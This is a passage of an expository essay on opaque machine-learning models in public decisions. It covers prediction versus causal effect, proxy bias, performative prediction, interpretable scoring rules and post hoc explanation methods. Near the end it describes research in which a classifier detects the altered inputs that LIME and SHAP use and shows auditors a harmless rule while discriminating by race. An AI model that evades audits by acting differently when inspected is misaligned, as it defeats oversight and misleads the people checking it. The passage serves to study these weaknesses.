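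These safeguards work well in weather forecasting because forecasters can see within days that a network has started to go wrong. The developers of AIFS-SUBS noticed that one version lost some skill when they started it from a different kind of data than it had been adjusted to, and they could name the likely cause. Other public decisions give much slower feedback. Suppose an office makes 100 decisions a month using forecasts of what will happen to a family in two years. If a new benefits law makes the forecasts wrong tomorrow, the office will have made 2,400 decisions before it learns the first outcome. Monitoring the incoming cases may not help, because the families can look the same as before even though the same facts now lead to different results.

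Rare failures create a different difficulty, because it takes many cases to show that they are rare. If a system fails with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an office would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. An office with 1,000 cases a year would need about thirty years, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

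Waiting does not help when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as when a court detains a defendant and so never learns what they would have done if released. Under computational reliabilism, an office has no grounds for believing a system's output without evidence that the system is reliable for the people the office acts on.

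## Whether public decisions need causes or only predictions

A school may be excellent at forecasting which pupils will drop out without knowing whether tutoring would keep them enrolled. Denis and Varenne (2022), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l’apprentissage machine*, point out that machine learning models are not meant to represent causal links between their inputs and outputs, even though statisticians misleadingly call the inputs "explanatory" variables. Critics of opaque systems conclude that machine learning is not enough for public decisions, because these decisions are meant to change things. Defenders reply that a public office often needs only a good forecast. Each side is right about some decisions, and distinguishing them requires a little notation.

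### Observing and intervening

Let X stand for something an office can do and Y for an outcome it cares about. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would have if somebody set X to x in every case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish intervention from observation. For example, a storm is more probable when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not change the probability of a storm.

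Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils, of whom 400 have high need. It tutors 300 of these and 100 of the other 600, with these results:

| Group | Tutored | Of these, dropped out | Not tutored | Of these, dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Other | 100 | 5 (5%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| All pupils | 400 | 125 (31%) | 600 | 100 (17%) |

Tutored pupils drop out almost twice as often as other pupils, and a network could predict this accurately from the records. The overall figures are misleading because the district gave most of the tutoring to pupils who were already likely to leave. Among pupils with a similar risk of leaving, those who were tutored drop out less.

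The adjustment formula corrects for this. If Z is the factor that needs adjusting for (here, need), then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The formula weights each group's dropout rate by the group's share of all pupils. If the district tutored everyone, dropout would be (0.40 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.6) = 19%. If it tutored nobody, dropout would be (0.50 × 0.4) + (0.10 × 0.6) = 26%. The observed 31% comes from the same dropout rates as the 19%, but high-need pupils make up 75% of the tutored pupils and only 40% of the district: (0.40 × 0.75) + (0.05 × 0.25) = 31%.

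Tutoring everyone would therefore cut dropout from 26% to 19%. An official who treated the accurate prediction as advice would end a programme that works, and the number of pupils dropping out would rise from 225 to 260.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions the formula needs to give the right answer. Within each level of need, the choice of whom to tutor must be as good as random. This fails if teachers picked the pupils who seemed most motivated and nobody recorded motivation. Each level of need must also include both tutored and untutored pupils, so that they can be compared. Finally, tutoring one pupil must not affect another, as it might if friends study together.

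Adjusting for everything on file can give a wrong estimate of a program's effect. If tutoring works by improving attendance, comparing pupils with equal attendance hides the benefit. To choose what to adjust for, analysts have to know or assume that a pupil's need for help comes before tutoring and attendance comes after it. A network's accuracy on past records is not evidence for or against that order.

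A randomised trial removes most of these difficulties, because assigning places by lottery breaks the link between need and tutoring. The trial can show that tutoring works without showing why. So an office may know the effect of its actions without the deeper understanding that Socrates wanted, and without examining the inner workings of any network.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

The best-known defence of prediction comes from economists. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

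They express the difference in one equation. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the action's direct value, which depends on the outcome Y. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so calculating this term requires a prediction. The second term is how much the action changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, and the first is zero for the rain dance, which has no direct value.

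Their main example is hip and knee replacement for patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The operation relieves pain, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year has gone through it largely for nothing. Of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 1.4% died in the first month and 4.2% in the following eleven. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in those eleven months. (The article's text gives 56%, but the lower figure, from its table, fits better with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.)

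A simulation reassigned the surgery places of the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients with average risk. This would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four in five of those who lost their place. Medicare would still have to judge whether that exchange is fair.

The surgery example also depends on more causal knowledge than the umbrella comparison suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because surgery itself may cause them, and they checked that the riskiest patients did not seem to have more to gain from it. Prediction was enough because doctors already knew from earlier work that the operation helps, just as people already know that umbrellas keep off rain.

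Bail decisions are a harder case because detention changes the outcome, but the court knows how, at least in the short term, since a person in jail cannot commit crimes outside it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated replacing judges' rankings of defendants by risk with an algorithm's. In the simulation, crime fell by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or the jail population fell by about 40% without an increase in crime. Courts also use such scores to order supervised release, which ranges from electronic tagging to counselling. Liu and colleagues note that the effect of supervised release on reoffending is unclear. A risk score may therefore be of little help in choosing whom to counsel, even if it is accurate enough for deciding whom to detain.

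Supporters of prediction can point to large gains. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the public return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each one would produce benefits while paying for itself. They saw this as a reason to spend much more on developing and carefully evaluating the algorithms, not to introduce them everywhere at once.

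A prediction is enough for a decision when all of the following hold:

- The action does not change the predicted outcome, or changes it by an amount the office already knows.
- The office knows how much each action is worth under each outcome.
- The records measure the outcome the office cares about, under the conditions in which it will decide.
- The predictions are accurate enough to lead to better choices than the office would make without them.

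### When the records measure something else

The pneumonia network that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk did not meet the condition about records. The hospital needed to know how likely these patients were to die if it sent them home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), but the records mostly showed how they fared in intensive care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s chose between a neural network and a simpler statistical model for predicting patients' risk of death. On one set of patients, the network rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of such pairs, compared with 77% for the simpler model. The researchers still chose the simpler model for use with patients, because they could correct how it handled asthma but could not tell what similar errors the network had learned. Pregnant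 women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. A trial that sent severely ill asthmatic patients home at random would answer the question, but no hospital could ethically run it.

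Records can also mislead when they measure the wrong outcome. US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected anyone who scored higher than 97% of patients. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be selected.

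The algorithm did not use race, and it was good at predicting its target, the cost of a patient's care. At the median score, the following year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients incurred $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care or received less of it. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

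Obermeyer and colleagues also explain how a causal question became a prediction question. The health system wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the programme. It assumed these were the patients with the greatest need, and the developers then used cost to measure need. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with illness. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The new target measures need much better, but it does not show that the neediest patients benefit most, since some may be too ill for extra appointments to help.

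### Accurate forecasts and better outcomes

For some outcomes, even prediction is difficult. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that used data from a long-running study of American families. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families between a child's birth and age nine. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Teams could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

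The organisers scored models by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries.

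The competition took place in 2017, and newer methods or other data might do better. But the teams used very different techniques, and their predictions were still closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the data lacked the necessary information. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the outcomes were hard to predict. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

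Salganik and colleagues found it puzzling that scientists had published more than 750 articles using these data, and believed they had learned a good deal about family life, yet nobody could predict what would happen to a given family. One possible explanation is that people can know what causes an outcome without being able to predict it for individuals. For example, a school district may know from a trial that tutoring lowers the dropout rate among high-need pupils by ten percentage points, without being able to identify any pupil whom tutoring will keep in school.

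Since 2012 Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. It uses large collections of decision trees rather than deep networks. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The system sorted them well. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk.

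Schools are supposed to help pupils labelled as at high risk of not graduating, and that help should make the prediction wrong. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between the moderate-risk and high-risk labels. These pupils were almost identical, so a gap in their graduation rates would be an effect of the label. They estimated that the high-risk label raised graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so it may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off, not to those at greatest risk.

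Other evidence is mixed. A 2014 trial by the US Department of Education randomly assigned an early warning system to about half of 73 schools, which together had about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but did no better on other outcomes such as grades and suspensions. Liu and colleagues report that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The university tested forecasts together with a specific form of help, whereas schools in Wisconsin decided for themselves how to respond to a label, which may partly explain the difference in results.

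Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the pupils the full model placed in the riskiest 11%, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model. If help adds five percentage points to every pupil's chance of graduating, it will do as much good in either group. As Perdomo told The Markup (2023), data about whole schools also give the state more to act on. The state can hire teachers for a school, and five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

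Their argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. They found no sign of large differences between the types of pupil they compared, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out. A school-based approach also neglects struggling pupils at good schools. Still, the study shows that a more accurate forecast may add little when the difficulty is finding help that works.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

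The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why patterns in past data are a poor guide to new policies. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some hoped that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the pattern no longer held. This argument, the Lucas critique, applies whenever people adapt to a policy. Similarly, a risk score based on data from before a bail reform may overestimate the danger that defendants pose after it. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for this problem.

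A forecast can by itself influence the outcome it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did. Three later scholars answered that a forecaster can take the reaction into account. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will come true once people have reacted to it.

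Suppose 40% of a group of pupils would drop out without help, and their school gives more help when the forecast dropout rate is higher. If the forecast is p%, then (40 − 0.6p)% drop out. A forecast of 25% is accurate, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. A forecast of 40% is far less accurate, because only 16% then drop out, but it is much better for the pupils.

If the school helps only pupils whose forecast risk of dropping out reaches a cut-off, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the cut-off is 30% and help reduces the dropout rate from 35% to 20%. A forecast of 35% is too high because the school then helps, and a forecast of 20% is too low because it doesn't. The forecaster can still be right on average by randomly giving two thirds of the pupils a forecast just under 30% and the rest a forecast of exactly 30%. About 30% of the pupils will then drop out, but the forecaster achieves this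 accuracy by denying help to two thirds of the pupils.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect people, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events towards a particular outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about, which differs from finding models that improve those data.

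In medicine, acting on a model's predictions can make a harmful model look good. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, half of whom have a certain marker in their blood. With treatment, 40% of the patients with the marker die, as do 20% of the others. A model correctly rates the marker as a sign of high risk, so the hospital decides that treating patients with the marker is futile and stops. Their death rate rises to 60%, which means 20 more deaths, yet the model's accuracy improves. When a patient who died is paired with one who survived, the model rates the patient who died as higher risk in 71% of pairs, up from 62% before the change, counting ties as half.

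An office that monitored only accuracy would count this result as a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore recommends that hospitals judge such models mainly by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes. This problem seriously limits the reliabilist safeguard of comparing outputs with outcomes as they arrive.

### Choosing cases by risk or by effect

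*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that introducing a predictive model is itself an intervention in Pearl's sense. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the model, the decisions people make with it and the results together. They compare two rules for deciding who gets help. One selects by risk, helping the people whose expected outcome without help, Y(0), is worst. The other selects by effect, helping the people with the greatest expected difference between their outcome with help, Y(1), and Y(0).

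In the tutoring example, the two rules lead to the same choice, because tutoring lowers dropout by ten points among high-need pupils and by five among the others. But suppose tutoring lowered dropout among high-need pupils only from 50% to 48%, because they were dropping out for lack of stable housing. If the district followed an accurate forecast of risk and gave its 400 places to these pupils, 252 of the 1,000 pupils would drop out. If it gave the places to other pupils instead, 240 would.

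Choosing whom to help by the expected effect has its own drawbacks. Liu and colleagues accept that helping the neediest people first may be right even when others would gain more, and ask only that institutions discuss this choice openly. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks. Nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without tutoring, so an estimated effect for one pupil can't be checked the way a forecast can be checked against what happened. An office can only compare groups, preferably ones it assigned at random.

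Learning about causes does not require a transparent model. A deep network can estimate effects from trial data, and a district can test an opaque system by giving it to randomly chosen schools and comparing their graduation rates with those of the other schools. The need for causes is therefore a reason not to rely on past accuracy alone, rather than an objection to opacity itself. Opacity still matters indirectly, because it makes errors like the one about asthma harder to notice before anyone runs a trial.

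### Whether large models learn causes

A network that had learned how the world works might predict the effects of actions nobody has tried. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, tested this idea in 2024 with a network trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Closing a street is an intervention, and the network's accuracy on ordinary journeys did not indicate that it would fail after one.

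In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it further to give the force acting on a planet, which follows from Newton's law of gravitation. Its answers did not fit that law, and the formula that best summarised them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned separate shortcuts instead of one law. In *Interprétabilité et explicabilité pour l’apprentissage machine*, Denis and Varenne (2019) had warned against taking a representation to be true to reality merely because it predicts well, a mistake they call a pragmatic sophism.

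These experiments tested fairly small networks trained for one task, so they do not show what the largest general models of late 2026 have learned. Language models also learn from text in which people describe causes and report experiments. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could correctly identify which of two things, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other for 97% of the pairs in a standard test. An official could use such a model to help choose which factors to adjust for. But people had already written about most of these pairs, and no text reports the effect of a new tutoring programme in a particular district.

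Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. So prediction can lead to causal knowledge if conditions vary enough. An office can use this result to choose better tests, because good performance after several real changes of policy is much stronger evidence that a model has learned about causes than a long record under one policy.

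### How to tell which kind of decision it is

A reliable prediction may be enough when a public office is adapting to an outcome, but an office that wants to change the outcome must know the effect of its action. An official can tell which case applies by stating the reason for the action in one sentence and checking whether it uses "because" or "so that". People take an umbrella *because* it will rain, which is adapting to the weather, but they dance *so that* it will rain, which is trying to change it. An office trying to change an outcome may already know the effect of its action, as it does when it replaces a corroded pipe. If it does not, it needs a trial or a careful comparison, however accurate the forecast is.

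| Decision | Reason for it | What the office needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Open cooling centres | because a heatwave is coming | how likely the heatwave is |
| Postpone a knee operation | because the patient will probably die within the year | the patient's risk, and how much such patients gain from surgery |
| Replace a water main | so that it will not burst | which main is likely to burst, since the effect of a new pipe is known |
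| Detain a defendant | so that he commits no crime before trial | his risk if released, and what detention does to him afterwards |
| Order counselling | so that a defendant does not reoffend | whether counselling reduces reoffending |
| Tutor a pupil | so that she stays in school | how much tutoring helps pupils like her |

The official should then ask how the predicted outcome came to be recorded. If earlier decisions influenced it, as intensive care did for asthmatic patients, the forecast describes what happens under those decisions. If the records contain only a stand-in, such as cost used in place of need, somebody has to check the stand-in separately for each group affected.

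An office that visits a family because a neural network forecasts trouble in two years is trying to prevent that trouble. Even with a perfect forecast, the office would still need to find out whether such visits help, make no difference, or make things worse by marking the family as a risk.

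## Whether the models can be made intelligible

The office that forecasts which families will be in difficulty may not need a deep network, because its records are tables of facts such as ages, incomes and past claims. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for data like these, a model small enough to read usually predicts about as well as an opaque one. She wants public bodies to use such interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. If she is right, public offices could avoid much of the opacity in their models.

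### Models small enough to read

What counts as interpretable varies from field to field, and Rudin doubts that one definition could cover them all. For tables of data, the number of terms is often a good guide, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. One of her examples estimates the risk that police will arrest a person within three years of release from prison. It has five terms:

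| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | +1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | +1 |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73%. A 22-year-old man with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has a total of 2 and therefore a risk of 73%. If one of those arrests was of another man with the same name, the 22-year-old can work out that the mistake raised his risk from 50% to 73%.

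A computer chose these terms from data. Algorithms of this kind look for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of terms

where λ is the price of an extra term. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a term only if it prevents at least one error in every 100 cases. The search is hard because there are so many possible models, but an algorithm called CORELS found the best list of rules for a set of Florida records in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else.

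COMPAS, the proprietary program that US courts use, draws on more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, it produces false alarms and misses at about the same rates as the three rules. The long form also makes data-entry errors likely. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, though, since Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it classified only about 65% of these defendants correctly.

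Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Accuracy improved much more when the analysts could read a model, find faults in the data behind it, correct them and try again. The most accurate models they ended up with were also small.

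Many different models often score equally well on the same data, and Rudin infers from this that one of them is probably simple.

In other studies too, simple or readable models have performed about as well as more complex ones. In the competition to predict how children's lives would turn out, a four-variable model nearly matched the best entries. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern with a readable model that added up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. That model ranked patients by risk slightly better than a large collection of decision trees did.

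More recent comparisons of methods for tabular data have mostly compared opaque methods with each other. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues reported in 2022 that large collections of decision trees beat deep networks on medium-sized tables. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented a network, trained in advance on artificial tables, that beat the trees on small ones. Complexity therefore sometimes improves predictions. It helps least when the records contain little information about the outcome, as is often the case in forecasts about people's lives, because there are then no further patterns for a complicated model to detect.

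An office can find out whether an interpretable model would be as accurate as an opaque one by building both and testing them on its own cases. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Her stronger proposal would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. She accepts that interpretable models take more work and more knowledge of the field, and that many organisations lack staff who can build them. She thinks the analysts' extra time is easily justified when a decision may keep someone in prison.

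### Where no simple model exists

A short rule about the colours of an image's pixels cannot pick out a tumour. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that designers can still build some of it into a network. She, Chaofan Chen and other colleagues built one that identifies a bird by comparing patches of its photograph with patches from training photographs, so that a user can see which head or wing the network matched. But the network computes the similarity in its hidden layers, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that traces of file compression, which people hardly notice, could change which patches matched.

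Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried another design in 2020. Their network first estimates named features, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then grades the arthritis from those features alone. A radiologist who disagrees with the network about a bone spur can correct its estimate and see how the grade changes. The step from pixels to bone spurs remains opaque, but she can check its result by looking at the X-ray.

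No simple model can handle language, since no list of rules can summarise an arbitrary letter from a claimant. An office can still decide the claim by a short published rule, after a language model extracts the rent and the date of the move and a clerk checks both against the letter.

Weather forecasters have no such intelligible alternative. If they replaced AIFS with the conventional physical model, they would gain equations that physicists can read and that express known laws, but a single forecast would still take far more calculations than anyone could follow from input to output. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tables of facts about people, which many public decisions rely on, and weakest for the tasks that made deep learning famous.

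### How a post hoc explanation works

Where an office does use an opaque model, it may turn to a post hoc explanation. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any model. It treats the model as a sealed box and needs only its outputs:

1. Perturb the case, by making many slightly altered copies of it.
2. Query the model, by recording its output for each copy.
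3. Weight the copies, so that those most like the original count most.
4. Fit a simple model to these weighted outputs and present it as the explanation.

The weight of a copy is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width the user chooses. The simple model is usually a sum of a few terms, fitted to minimize the weighted squared differences between its outputs and the opaque model's.

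The two-unit network from the start of this account can serve as the opaque model. Take the case (3, 1), whose output is 1, and change only x1. With σ set to 1, the copies look like this:

| x1 | Network's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.02 |

The copies lie evenly on both sides of the case, so the slope of the best line is the weighted sum of distance times output, divided by the weighted sum of squared distances. The two nearest copies add 0.37 × (2 + 4) to the numerator and 0.37 × (1 + 1) to the denominator. The two farthest add 0.02 × (6 + 12) and 0.02 × (4 + 4). The slope is about 2.9, so the explanation is that each extra unit of x1 adds roughly 2.9 points.

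The exact local rule, 3·x1 − 8·x2, gives 3 points, so LIME's estimate is good. But if the user chooses a very large width, all the copies count almost equally and the slope drops to 2.4, because the far copies follow other local rules. Nothing in the network determines which width is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues more generally that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

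For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. The program was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure because the test messages had the same quirk.

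Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases in which LIME must fail. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model's output curves sharply near the case being explained, no straight line will fit it. But LIME can measure how well its simple model fits the copies, and users can ask for that measurement.

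SHAP, another popular method, divides the output among the inputs, using a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the comparison case is (2, 2), where the network's output is −6, which leaves 7 points to divide. Changing x1 from 2 to 3 adds 1 point if x2 is still 2, but 3 points if x2 has already changed to 1. SHAP averages these and credits x1 with 2 points. Likewise, x2 gets 5 points, the average of 4 and 6.

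A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. If the office acts on every score above zero, it would not have acted on the person at (3, 1) had x2 been 1.125 instead of 1. Rudin gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change to the input may not be the easiest for the applicant, who might have less trouble raising her income than paying off the debt.

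### Whether the explanations are faithful

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot always match the model, because one that did would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains an output the model did not give.

Even an explanation that reproduces every output may give the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race and may affect the scores nonlinearly, so a linear formula could use race to make up for the effects it misses. She thinks the field should call such formulas summaries of predictions, not explanations.

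Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, have a similar problem. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erased its learning, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same maps as before because they were mostly tracing the edges in the photograph.

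Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest supplier could manipulate the explanations LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a person's data. These copies often look unlike any real person's data, so a program can learn to detect them. The researchers built a classifier that classified real defendants by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an altered copy. Because LIME and SHAP tested it mostly on altered copies, their explanations often featured the harmless rule. LIME was easier to manipulate than SHAP. An auditor who relies on such a method therefore has to trust the supplier she is supposed to be checking.

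These experiments left open whether better versions might succeed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods cannot guarantee success. The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is common for images. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects, it gives each factor the contribution that factor would have on its own.

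The difficulty arises even with one factor. Suppose two models score people only by how many months they have been out of work. Both give 0.3 for the comparison case of 12 months and 0.5 for a claimant with 24. A complete method must give the factor a contribution of +0.2 in both models, since no other factor can account for the difference. But the score may rise steadily in one model, while in the other it climbs to 0.8 at 18 months and then falls. Another month out of work would raise the claimant's score in the first model and lower it in the second, so she cannot tell from +0.2 which way her score would move.

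Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many factors and to any class of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. No way of inferring a model's behavior from the contributions is guaranteed, across the whole class, to do better than a coin toss, which is right half the time whichever way the model behaves. Even a contribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the factor.

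This result concerns the worst case, and the methods may work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods can fail on average too. For very small changes to the input, computing the slope of the model's output at the case in question was more reliable.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. If an office recorded the wrong rent for a claimant, it can run the model again with the right rent and compare the scores. This shows exactly how much the error changed her score, without any theory of explanation. The method works less well when nobody knows what to ask, because an auditor cannot try every combination of facts and has to guess which ones matter.

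People can ask a language model for its reasons, but the reasoning it writes out is not a complete account of how it reached its answer. To learn more, researchers have to look at the model's calculations.

### Research on the inside of networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by finding its parts, learning what each one does and tracing how they work together. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, one of the network's units. If one neuron responded only to ears and another only to tails, researchers could readily see which features led the network to classify an image as a cat.

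For years, researchers believed that individual neurons seldom represent single concepts. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks store concepts in combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

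Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a sum of a few "features". This worked well on a very small language model in 2023, but much less well on large ones. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature supposed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Features taken from networks with random parameters could also score well on common measures, the same weakness Adebayo's team had found in saliency maps.

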